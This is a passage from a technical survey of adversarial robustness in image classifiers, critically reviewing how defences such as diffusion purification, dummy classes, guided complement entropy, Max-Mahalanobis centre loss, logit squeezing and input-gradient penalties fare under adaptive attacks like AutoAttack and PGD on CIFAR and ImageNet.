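An adaptive attack is designed for a specific defence by someone who knows how that defence works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences whose creators had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

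AutoAttack can fail even when gradients are available, if it optimizes the wrong objective. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) proposed reducing the conflict between clean and robust accuracy by pairing each real class with a dummy class. During training, the model learns to classify unaltered cat images as "cat" and attacked ones as "dummy cat", and at test time it reports both as "cat".

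AutoAttack is designed to push the correct class's logit below some other logit. The easiest way is often to raise the logit of the correct class's dummy partner, which leaves the final answer correct. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead lowers both logits together, giving more weight to the higher one. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy fell from 58.61% under AutoAttack to 29.52% under DAWA, while clean accuracy was 88.81%. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy fell from 25.20% to 10.55%.

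The dummy-class ResNet-18 beat the ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18 from the robust alignment experiments by about 6 points in clean accuracy and about 12 points in robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The adaptive attack lowered its robust accuracy to about 17 points below the ordinary model's. The training recipes may differ, but the dummy-class model appeared to avoid the trade-off mostly because of the choice of attack.

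Diffusion purification is another common case. It adds noise to an image, then removes it with a diffusion model, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes too. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure against this defence to vanishing or exploding gradients, heavy memory use and high randomness. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) recommends using PGD instead, averaging over the randomness and computing gradients through the whole purification process where memory allows. Tested this way, two purification methods had robust accuracy of 33.48% and 24.06%, well below their published figures, and a related defence had zero.

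Kassis and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Talluri, found that diffusion purification's robustness collapses when the attacker computes gradients correctly and samples enough random runs. In *TARO* (2026), two standard purification methods scored 0.0% on CIFAR-10 under DiffBreak, an attack from Kassis's group. DiffBreak makes smooth, broad changes and limits them by visual similarity rather than an ℓp budget, so these scores aren't comparable with results at 8/255.

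Defences that intervene only on suspicious inputs need yet another kind of test. *ATAC* (2025) describes a method that corrects the internal representation of an image when it detects signs of an attack. One of the adaptive attacks in its evaluation is designed to trigger the correction while searching for a change to the image that makes the corrected answer wrong.

### Certified accuracy as a lower bound

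Certified accuracy counts only the images for which a proof rules out a successful attack, so true robust accuracy lies between two measurable figures:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

One kind of robustness proof relies on a bound on how much a network can amplify a change to its input. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) considers a network that turns an image into internal features, which a simple classifier then labels. Suppose the features never move more than L times as far as the input, and the classifier's answer stays the same when the features move by up to r. The prediction then stays the same for any input change up to r/L. For example, with r = 1 and L = 4, the guaranteed distance is 0.25.

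The limit must hold for every possible change near the image. Khan and colleagues penalised violations at randomly sampled points during training, which can miss violations elsewhere, so they describe their results as empirical rather than certified. Prach and Lampert's networks are designed so that their limit always holds.

When a model's certified accuracy is close to its accuracy under attack, the two bounds confine its true robust accuracy to a narrow range. For one MNIST model at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, Croce and Hein give a certified accuracy of 93.32% and measured 93.96% under AutoAttack, so the true figure for those test images lies within that 0.64-point range. The attack in the model's original paper had given 96.38%, which was at least 2.4 points too high.

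A robust model can have low certified accuracy if the proof is too weak. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that exact verification was often impractical even for modest networks, and that the best uncertified defences had far higher estimated robustness than the certified ones. Certificates also cover only the images tested and depend on correct software. Talluri cites a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established verification programs.

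## Losses that reshape the model's outputs

Several research groups blame the fragility of standard networks on cross-entropy, which doesn't account for how probability is divided among the wrong classes and always rewards greater confidence. They propose losses that also control the wrong classes, the size of the logits or the arrangement of the network's internal features. They argue that such a loss separates the classes more widely, so an attacker has to alter an image more to change its predicted class. Training still uses ordinary images, takes little or no extra computation and keeps the clean accuracy of a standard network.

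In their creators' tests, these losses mostly preserved clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy above zero. Where other researchers tested such models with stronger attacks, nearly all of the robustness disappeared.

### Why changed outputs can mislead an attack

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, give a simple estimate of how robust a prediction is. Suppose the logits change linearly near an image whose correct class is y. The smallest ℓ∞ change that lets a wrong class j overtake y is then

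[z(y) − z(j)] / ‖∇z(y) − ∇z(j)‖₁

The numerator is the correct class's lead. The denominator is the sum of the absolute differences between the two gradients, which measures how fast an attacker can reduce the lead. With a lead of 8 and a denominator of 400, the estimate is 0.02, or about 5/255. Dividing every logit by 10 reduces the lead to 0.8 and the denominator to 40, so the estimate is still 0.02.

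A loss computed from the outputs on training images can set the lead directly, but it does not measure the denominator, which depends on how the outputs change around each image. Robustness improves only if the denominator shrinks relative to the lead, and these losses can cause that only as a side effect.

They do, however, change the gradient that a standard attack follows. For cross-entropy, that gradient is

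−(1 − p(y)) · ∇z(y) + Σ p(j) · ∇z(j)

with the sum over the wrong classes. If p(y) is almost 1, this gradient can vanish, as in the earlier two-class example of gradient masking. If the wrong classes all have the same probability, the attack pushes towards all of them at once instead of towards the easiest one. In both cases the attack can fail even though the decision boundary is as close as before.

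The choice of attack loss affects measured robustness for models in general, not just those trained with losses that reshape their outputs. When Croce and Hein ran the same automatic version of PGD on 43 models, average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy as the attack loss and 48.53% with the logit ratio from AutoAttack. Tramèr and colleagues therefore start by hypothesising that cross-entropy is a poor loss for attacking a defence that changes the training loss.

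### Evening out the wrong classes

Guided complement entropy, the 2019 loss from Chen and colleagues, spreads the probability left over from the correct class evenly among the wrong ones. Let q(j) = p(j) / (1 − p(y)) be wrong class j's share of that leftover probability, and let H(q) = −Σ q(j) log q(j) be the entropy of the shares, which is largest when they are all equal. Training minimises

−p(y)^α · H(q) / log(K − 1)

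where K is the number of classes. The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, but the accompanying description, with values between 0 and −1, matches this version.

With ten classes, p(y) = 0.9 and α = 1/3, the loss is −0.97 if the remaining 0.1 is spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, and 0 if one wrong class has all of it. Cross-entropy is 0.105 in both cases. The factor p(y)^α keeps the pressure towards equal probabilities for the wrong classes low while the network is still unsure of the correct class.

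Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-56 on the CIFAR datasets and ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under 40-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04, about 10/255.

| Dataset | Clean, cross-entropy | Clean, new loss | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.01% | 92.82% | 0.00% | 5.91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.10% | 68.25% | 0.04% | 2.94% |
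| Tiny ImageNet | 60.46% | 61.44% | 0.00% | 9.52% |

Clean accuracy did not fall with a suitable α, but with α = 1/2 it was 1.2 points below the baseline on CIFAR-10 and 8.7 points below on CIFAR-100. The gain in robustness was small even in the paper's own tests. The CIFAR-10 model's accuracy was 41.22% against a one-step attack, 19.59% against a ten-step attack and 5.91% against 40-step PGD, so a longer attack might well have lowered it further. These results could support Claim C at most.

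There is also reason to doubt the gradient attacks, which Chen and colleagues define as maximising the training loss. If that loss was guided complement entropy itself, an attack could reach its maximum, 0, by moving all the leftover probability to one wrong class while p(y) stayed at 0.9 and the prediction remained correct. Tramèr and colleagues call such an attack loss inconsistent, because even a perfect search for its maximum may not produce a misclassification.

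The result for the Carlini–Wagner attack is also doubtful. The attack looks for the smallest change that fools the network, with no fixed limit on its size, so it should eventually succeed on every image. Yet it left 25.6% accuracy on MNIST, which is more a sign that the search failed than that the network is robust.

Guided complement entropy is not among the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked. Li and colleagues provide a partial independent check, having trained VGG-13 networks with it for comparison with their own loss. On Tiny ImageNet, it gave 32.8% clean accuracy, against 38.2% for cross-entropy. Under ten-step PGD with a budget of 0.005, it gave 8.9% accuracy, against 11.3% for cross-entropy. Neither the clean-accuracy benefit nor the robustness benefit carried over to this network, though Li and colleagues may not have tuned a competing loss well.

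Tramèr and colleagues attacked groups of networks trained with a related loss, which rewards high entropy in the group's combined output and differences between the networks' probabilities for the wrong classes. The original paper reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of only 0.01. Tripling the attack's step size lowered this to 26%, and using 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Repeated starts and a second type of attack brought it to zero.

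Chen and colleagues also used their loss to update the weights during adversarial training. Accuracy under PGD at 0.04 was 41.57%, compared with 41.50% with cross-entropy, so nearly all of that robustness came from the adversarial examples.

### Widening the lead over the closest rival

Li and colleagues noticed that a successful attack usually moves an image into the class that the network had ranked second. Their probabilistically compact loss (2020) therefore asks for a large gap between the correct class and every wrong one:

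Σ max(0, p(j) + ξ − p(y)) + λ · max(0, z(y) − z(r))

The sum is over the wrong classes, and r is the most probable of them. Li and colleagues set ξ = 0.995 and λ = 0.05. They intend the first part of the loss to widen the gap in probability and the second, the logit constraint, to make that gap harder to cross.

The first part does less than this description suggests. Whenever p(y) is below 0.995, every term in the sum is positive. For ten classes, the terms add up to

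9.955 − 10 · p(y)

The probabilities of the individual wrong classes cancel out, so on all such images this part depends only on p(y), as cross-entropy does, and puts no special weight on the most probable wrong class.

The argument for the logit constraint also has a gap. Li and colleagues show that a small lead implies a small gradient, but they assume that the image is still classified correctly after the attack, which is the property the loss is supposed to create. Without that assumption, a smaller lead could be easier for the attacker to overcome.

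With VGG-13, the new loss gave a clean accuracy of 91.2% on CIFAR-10 and 94.7% on SVHN, compared with 91.6% and 94.9% for cross-entropy. Under 40-step PGD at 0.04, the new loss gave 27.6% on both datasets and cross-entropy gave zero. ResNet-56 trained with the new loss was much less accurate under the same attack, at 10.2% on CIFAR-10.

The CIFAR-100 comparison gives no evidence that the loss improves clean accuracy. Accuracy appeared to rise from 40.2% to 67.7%, but the baseline was very weak, since Chen and colleagues' ResNet-56 had reached 68.1% with cross-entropy.

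Li and colleagues argue that their results do not come from gradient masking, partly because attacks without access to the model's gradients did worse than PGD. On CIFAR-100, however, one such attack did better than PGD, which is a standard warning sign of gradient masking. At a budget of 0.015, PGD left 52.6% accuracy, while SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs alone, left 22.1%.

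They also say that attacks almost always succeed at large budgets, but PGD at a budget of 0.3 left 39.7% accuracy on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, PGD with momentum left 34.3% at 0.04 and still left 32.4% at 0.2, a budget five times as large. The Carlini–Wagner attack left 78.0% on MNIST with a limit of 100 steps and 30.1% with a limit of 1,000. Several of these attacks evidently stopped far short of the worst case.

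All the robustness figures for this loss come from Li and colleagues and need to be checked with stronger attacks. Even without those checks, the results do not support Claim A, because the lowest accuracies in their tables rule it out as a reading.

In a separate experiment, half of each training batch consisted of adversarial examples. The new loss then reached 33.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a budget of 0.04, compared with 11.4% for cross-entropy trained the same way. But 11.4% is a weak baseline, since Chen and colleagues had reached 41.5% with cross-entropy and adversarial training at the same test budget, although with a different network and training recipe.

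### Giving each class its own region

Other losses act on the network's internal features just before classification. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, begin with the finding by Schmidt and colleagues that robustness can require far more training data. They reason that if the features of each class lie close together, every image has many neighbours of its own class, which may partly make up for the shortage. Their Max-Mahalanobis centre loss is

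½ ‖g(x) − μ(y)‖²

where g(x) is the list of features for image x and μ(y) is a fixed point for class y. Before training, an algorithm places the class centres at the same distance from zero and as far apart as possible. The network then assigns each image to the class with the nearest centre.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-32, clean accuracy was 92.7% with the new loss and 92.9% with cross-entropy. Under 50-step PGD at 8/255, accuracy was 24.8% with the new loss and 3.6% with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was one point lower with the new loss than with cross-entropy.

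Pang and colleagues tested their defence more carefully than many other researchers tested theirs. They adapted PGD to attack the centre loss directly and also tried SPSA. Increasing the number of samples per SPSA step from 128 to 8,192 lowered accuracy from 57% to 37%, which shows that a gradient-free attack with too few samples can make a defence look much more robust than it is.

Tramèr and colleagues say the defence had no adaptive evaluation. That overlooks these tests, but their own attack was much stronger. They first looked at the logits and found that the largest was usually near 0 and the others near −200. This follows from the geometry, because with ten class centres at distance 10 from zero, the squared distance between any two is about 222. A softmax over negative squared distances then gives a wrong class a probability of around 10⁻⁹⁶, which is far too small for single precision.

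Dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%, even though the division changes no prediction. The next attack dropped the softmax and moved each image's features directly towards the centre of each wrong class in turn, and it counted as successful if any attempt worked. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031. Pang and colleagues had used a similar objective with a target class and measured 26.6%, so trying all nine wrong classes was probably important to the improvement.

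Adding the centre loss to adversarial training might still help. In experiments by Pang and colleagues, it raised clean accuracy from 80.9% to 81.8% and accuracy under 50-step PGD from 53.9% to 55.0%. Those models were trained on adversarial examples, so the results are not evidence for a non-adversarial loss.

In *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) let the network learn its class centres. Their prototype conformity loss pulls an image's features towards the centre of its own class, pushes them away from the other centres and pushes the centres apart. They add it to cross-entropy at several depths of the network. This adds training time, since their ResNet-110 trains for 200 epochs with cross-entropy and then 300 more with the combined loss.

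They report 46.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 36.1% on CIFAR-100 under PGD at 0.03, with no drop in clean accuracy. They do not say in their introduction whether these models were also trained on adversarial examples, so the results cannot be credited to the loss alone. This defence is also not among the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues attacked.

Mustafa and colleagues support the method with a guarantee. If the closest features of two classes are more than 2λ apart, and no permitted change to an image moves its features by more than λ, no attack can succeed. This is correct, but their loss controls only the distance between classes. It uses the features of unaltered images and places no limit on λ. A network could move the classes twice as far apart and also make its features twice as sensitive, and attacks would be as easy as before.

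Error-correcting codes are another way to separate classes. Verma and Swami gave each class a string of zeros and ones and trained a group of networks to predict the digits, so that a few wrong digits would not change the answer. They reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with perturbations of up to 0.031. Tramèr and colleagues found that the implementation applied several functions in a row that made the gradients numerically unstable. They removed these steps and targeted each wrong class in their attack, which lowered accuracy to under 5%.

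### Making the logits smaller

Adversarial training produces networks with smaller logits and smaller gaps between the correct class's logit and the others. Shafahi and colleagues tested two methods of imitating these effects directly through the loss, to see whether this would produce robustness.

With K classes, label smoothing replaces the correct class's target probability of 1 with 1 − α + α/K and gives every other class α/K. Some experiments used α = 0.95, which with ten classes makes the target 0.145 for the correct class and 0.095 for each wrong class. Logit squeezing instead adds β‖z‖ to the loss, which penalizes the overall size of the logits z.

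With either method alone, 40-step PGD reduced accuracy on MNIST to 0.00%. Both methods became much more effective when Shafahi and colleagues added random noise to the training images. The combination does not search for harmful changes, but it trains on noisy images rather than unaltered ones, so it falls just outside the definition of a non-adversarial loss.

On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with logit squeezing and noise reached 92.68% clean accuracy and 52.55% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 87.25% and 45.84% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. This looked like strong support for Claim B. It did not support Claim A, because clean accuracy was still below the 96.00% that Bunzel reports for the same architecture with standard training.

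Shafahi and colleagues then attacked a similar model, which had 90.49% clean accuracy, with more steps. Its accuracy fell from 52.30% at 20 steps to 40.94% at 1,000, and they acknowledged that it was less robust to such attacks than the adversarially trained network. An even clearer warning sign was that one of their label-smoothing models kept 33.89% accuracy against 20-step PGD but only 2.04% against a single-step attack, which should be weaker.

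Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed logit squeezing in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They also proposed clean logit pairing, which encourages similar logits for pairs of unaltered images, and found it competitive with adversarial training on two datasets. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained their own versions of both methods, with noise, because Kannan and colleagues had not released theirs. On CIFAR-10 they used a small ResNet and a perturbation limit of 16/255, twice the usual limit.

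| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 400 steps | PGD, 400 steps, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 73.9% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial | 65.7% | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

The two longer attacks also used larger steps. Under the ten-step attack, logit squeezing seemed better than adversarial training in both clean and robust accuracy. The strongest attack reduced its robust accuracy to almost zero, leaving only its advantage in clean accuracy. The adversarially trained network was also weak at this budget, but its accuracy hardly changed when Mosbach and colleagues added more starts.

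On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, accuracy under attack fell from 70.6% to 5.0% with logit squeezing and from 95.2% to 88.0% with adversarial training. The strongest attack used 10,000 random starts. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found many separate peaks, so an attack could easily get stuck on a low one. SPSA, a gradient-free attack, also got stuck and left accuracy at 54.1%. The failure of a gradient-free attack therefore does not rule out this kind of false robustness.

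These experiments did not use the larger networks or stronger penalties of Shafahi and colleagues, so the 1.7% figure does not come from a re-test of their model. However, their own 1,000-step result suggests the same conclusion.

### Stopping the growth of confidence

A later example comes from Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Stationary Point Losses for Robust Model*. They point out that once a network has classified every training image correctly, it can keep lowering cross-entropy by enlarging its last-layer weights, without moving the decision boundary. Their remedy is a loss with its minimum at a limited level of confidence. One version is

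−0.25 · (1 − p)² · log p + η · p²

where p is the probability of the correct class. With η = 0.03, a value they use in a small two-dimensional example, this loss is lowest when p is about 0.77. The network then has no reason to become more confident.

Gao and colleagues prove that, at the minimum of the loss, the boundary passes midway between the features of images from different classes. The proof applies to features, not pixels, so it has the same weakness as the guarantee for prototype conformity loss. Two images can be far apart in feature space even when their pixels differ only slightly.

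They tested four architectures on CIFAR-10, more than most papers on these losses. The table shows accuracy under 40-step PGD at 8/255.

| Network | Clean, cross-entropy | Clean, new loss | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.18% | 76.06% | 0.14% | 50.96% |
| ResNet-34 | 76.13% | 77.08% | 0.11% | 47.14% |
| GoogLeNet | 80.01% | 78.72% | 2.22% | 23.66% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.24% | 79.46% | 0.90% | 33.76% |

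The ResNet-18 figures would be strong evidence for Claim A if they were correct, but the baselines are far below the 95% that standard networks commonly reach on CIFAR-10, and some of the attack results make no sense as robust accuracy on the test set. Under a one-step attack, the ResNet-18 trained with the new loss scored 90.56%, which is 14.5 points higher than its clean test accuracy. On CINIC-10, a larger dataset of similar images, a ResNet-18 had 14.09% clean accuracy and 59.0% under a multi-step attack. This may be because the attacks used training images, which the CIFAR-10 network classified perfectly before the attack.

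Doubling the perturbation budget also had suspiciously little effect. In a comparison with other losses, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell only from 47.8% at 8/255 to 46.7% at 16/255. All the attacks in the paper rely on gradients, so they could not show whether the gradients were misleading. The same comparison lists the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss at 24.8%, the figure from its original paper, although Tramèr and colleagues had reduced that accuracy to below 0.5% three years earlier.

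## Losses that penalise sensitivity to the input

Some losses directly penalise how fast a change to the image can reduce the correct class's lead over the other classes, usually through the input gradient. A loss that only reshapes the model's outputs can widen that lead but does not limit this sensitivity. Sensitivity penalties also have a firmer theoretical basis, because to a first approximation they minimise the same quantity as adversarial training. One of them has given an ImageNet model substantial robustness under AutoAttack, but it reduced clean accuracy almost as much as adversarial training did.

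### From the worst-case loss to a gradient penalty

Close to an image x, the loss changes almost linearly with the image:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇L(x)

Here ∇L(x) is the input gradient, and the dot means multiplying each entry of δ by the matching entry of the gradient and adding up the products. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε makes this sum as large as possible by moving every entry by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, as the fast gradient sign method does. Each entry then adds ε times the size of its gradient, so

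max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖₁

where ‖∇L(x)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Adversarial training minimises the average of the left-hand side, which requires a search. Training with a gradient penalty minimises the average of the right-hand side, which requires only the loss and its gradient at the unaltered image. With an ℓ2 budget, the gradient's Euclidean length replaces the sum.

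Drucker and LeCun penalised input gradients in 1991 to make networks more accurate on new data. In 2018, Ross and Doshi-Velez proposed the penalty as a defence against attacks. Finlay and Oberman (2019) reported in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* that results had been mixed and that the penalty had not matched adversarial training with several search steps.

### The error from curvature

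The linear estimate is too low wherever the loss curves upwards. Finlay and Oberman write ω(ε) for the largest amount by which the true loss can exceed the estimate after a change of size ε or less. The loss under attack is then at most

L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖₁ + ω(ε)

They apply this bound to the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, a loss that is negative as long as the prediction is right. Suppose this loss is −2 at some image, ‖∇L(x)‖₁ is 30 and ε is 8/255. To first order, the attacker can raise the loss by 0.94, to −1.06. No attack can succeed if ω(ε) is below 1.06, but the bound does not guarantee this if ω(ε) is larger. A gradient penalty reduces the 0.94 but does not directly affect ω(ε).

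The error can be especially large in networks built from ReLUs. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so its graph has a sharp corner. For example, the function max(0, 1000(x − 0.01)) has zero gradient at x = 0, but its value at x = 8/255 is about 21. A penalty on the gradient at x = 0 would be zero, and a gradient attack that started there would not move.

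ReLUs also make the penalty hard to minimise. The slope of a ReLU is either 0 or 1, so a slight change to the weights usually doesn't change any of the slopes. The derivative of the penalty therefore contains no information about how to move the points where the slopes switch between 0 and 1.

Many versions of the penalty use the square of the gradient's size. Finlay and Oberman derive this form by replacing the fixed budget with a cost of ‖δ‖²/(2κ), so that the attacker may make any change but pays more for larger ones. If the loss has curvature of at most C, the attacker can gain no more than

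κ / (2(1 − κC)) · ‖∇L(x)‖²

after paying the cost, provided that κC is less than 1. With κ = 0.1 and C = 5, curvature doubles the weight that the penalty needs. As κC approaches 1, the required weight grows without limit.

Finlay and Oberman avoided differentiating a gradient by estimating its size from how much the loss rose after a short step in the gradient's direction. They trained robust ImageNet models this way in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards and reported robustness competitive with adversarial training, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues consider no earlier gradient penalty competitive on ImageNet. The shortcut also makes the penalty harder to distinguish from adversarial training, because it evaluates the loss on an image shifted slightly in a direction that increases the loss.

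### Why a similar loss of accuracy is likely

For a linear classifier, the link between the two methods is exact. The score is a sum of the inputs weighted by w, so an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can lower it by up to ε‖w‖₁.

In the artificial dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, the classifier that averages the weak features has ‖w‖₁ = 1, so a perturbation budget of 0.06 can change its typical score from 0.03 to −0.03. A penalty strong enough to prevent this has to shift weight away from the weak features, which supply the last five percentage points of clean accuracy. Their theorem implies that no form of penalty could avoid that drop in accuracy.

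If a deep network's loss is nearly linear within the perturbation budget, the gradient-penalty and adversarial training objectives have nearly the same value for any setting of the weights, so training on either should produce similar networks with similar clean accuracy. If the loss is strongly curved, a network can have small gradients on the training images and still be easy to attack. It may keep its clean accuracy, but only because the penalty has failed to make it robust.

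Gradient penalties are therefore unlikely to give substantial robustness with no drop in clean accuracy (Claim A). It is more plausible that they give a smaller drop than adversarial training at equal robustness (Claim B), because two methods with similar training objectives can still perform differently on new images.

### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the Swin-B transformer to minimise

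0.8 · L(x) + 1.2 · ε‖∇L(x)‖₁

with ε = 4/255. Relative to the loss, the penalty has 1.5 times the weight in the first-order formula, so it corresponds to a budget of about 6/255. Training began from a standard pre-trained network and lasted 100 passes through the data. For comparison, they ran adversarial training with three search steps at 4/255, also from a pre-trained network. The robust accuracies below are for AutoAttack.

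| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust, 1/255 | Robust, 2/255 | Robust, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The robustness appears to be real. AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients, and accuracy under 100-step PGD fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew to 32/255, as it should. Training only on unaltered images, without searching for attacks, can therefore make a large network robust.

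Clean accuracy fell by 6.4 points with the gradient penalty and by 7.0 with adversarial training. Using the penalty instead of adversarial training therefore recovered only 0.6 points of clean accuracy, and it lowered robust accuracy at 4/255 by 4.5 points. This result counts against Claim A.

The comparison does not establish Claim B either, because the two robust models are not equally robust. In the ImageNet experiments of Salman and colleagues, reducing the perturbation budget in adversarial training from 4/255 to 2/255 raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 5.2 points, so a modest reduction in the budget could easily cancel a 0.6-point advantage.

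A heavier penalty made the comparison with adversarial training worse. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues raised the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4, lowered the weight on the ordinary loss to match, and trained the network for another 30 passes through the training data. Robust accuracy rose from 51.58% to 52.48%, but clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points to just over 76%. The resulting model trails the adversarially trained one by about one point of clean accuracy and 3.6 points of robust accuracy.

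Gradient measurements support the theoretical link between adversarial training and gradient penalties. For publicly available Swin-B models, the average ‖∇L(x)‖₁ was 3,892 after standard training and 37 after adversarial training, even though adversarial training doesn't explicitly penalise gradients. For the adversarially trained model, the average was 11 on images where a ten-step attack failed and 76 on images where it succeeded.

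Small gradients do not fully explain robustness, however. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the adversarially trained model had large gradients on most of the ordinary images it misclassified, while the penalised model often had small gradients on misclassified images too. The adversarially trained model also had many more near-zero gradients in the green colour channel. When they doubled the penalty on green to imitate this, both clean and robust accuracy fell slightly, so the cause of the remaining gap in robustness is still unclear.

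They also tried controlling the gradient's direction but not its size. They trained the network to align the gradient of a class's logit with the edges in the image, because gradients in robust models are strongest along the edges of objects. This model had 76.80% clean and 35.02% robust accuracy. It lost more clean accuracy than the adversarially trained model and was much less robust.

The gradient penalty's clearest advantage is speed. A batch took 0.75 seconds with standard training, 1.85 with the penalty and 2.94 with adversarial training.

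### The role of smooth activation functions

Each unit in a network applies a simple non-linear function, called an activation function, to its input. Swin transformers use GeLU, a smooth curve that resembles a ReLU with its corner rounded off. To test whether this explained their result, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a pre-trained ResNet-50 with GeLU or a similar smooth function called SiLU. The swap alone reduced clean accuracy to zero, so they retrained all the versions briefly before 50 passes of robust training.

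| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, robust | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GeLU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the gradient penalty but by only one point with adversarial training. This fits the curvature explanation. Adversarial training measures the loss at the altered image, so the loss it measures includes any sudden rise beyond a corner, while a gradient penalty uses only the gradient at the original image.

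With smooth activations, the penalised ResNet-50 had about one point more clean accuracy than the adversarially trained one and about three points less robust accuracy. Swin-B showed the same pattern. All the smooth ResNet-50s had clean accuracy at least 14 points below the 76.35% of a standard ResNet-50, though that network had a different training recipe.

Training with a strong penalty collapsed even on smooth networks if the optimiser was non-adaptive or the initial learning rate was too high. Earlier failures of gradient penalties may therefore be due more to unsuitable activations and training settings than to a flaw in the idea.

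Rounding off the corner does not determine how sharply the function should bend. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied this with a family of functions that includes

x / (1 + exp(−αx))

whose largest second derivative is α/2. With α = 1 this is SiLU, also called Swish, and as α grows it approaches ReLU. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 adversarially with many values of α and found the highest robust accuracy when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10.

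| Activation | Largest second derivative | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swish | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| GeLU | 0.8 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| Tuned function, α = 14 | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |
| ReLU | infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |

The tuned activation function raised clean accuracy by 2.0 points and robust accuracy by 3.4 points over ReLU. Part of the clean accuracy this network lost to adversarial training could therefore be recovered without changing the loss function.

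It is unclear how far this applies to gradient penalties, because the study used adversarial training for every robust model. A penalty depends more on the linear estimate than adversarial training does, so it might work best with gentler curves. Yu and colleagues also trained only one network per setting. They ranked Swish below ReLU, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found the reverse on ImageNet.

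Their explanation, that a function with too little curvature limits what the network can represent, is also questionable. The function with α = 14 is SiLU with its input multiplied by 14 and its output divided by 14, and a network can make the same adjustment through its weights. The benefit more likely comes from how easily training finds good weights.

### Margin losses and a test that misled

Related losses are designed to increase the distance from each image to the decision boundary. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues estimated this distance, R, by dividing the correct class's lead by the rate at which an attacker can reduce that lead. Shafahi and colleagues later used the same estimate. Elsayed and colleagues' loss adds a penalty of max(0, γ − R), which is positive for every image whose estimated distance is less than γ.

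The estimate includes the sensitivity, which output-based losses leave out, but training makes little use of it. Differentiating the sensitivity takes a lot of computation, so Elsayed and colleagues treat it as a constant when they update the weights. Each update then increases the lead, with no signal to reduce the sensitivity. If the sensitivity grows as fast as the lead, the true distance stays the same.

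Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, tested this loss on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, an older convolutional network, at a budget of 8/255. They also tested several additions and DyART, a more elaborate method that searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary. The table compares results under AutoAttack and under one of its component attacks, Auto-PGD on cross-entropy. For each method except the baseline, it shows the model that did best against Auto-PGD.

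| Training | Clean accuracy | Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | Full AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Margin loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| Margin loss after a period of standard training | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| The same, with a heavy exponential penalty | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| Margin loss with distances found by search | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

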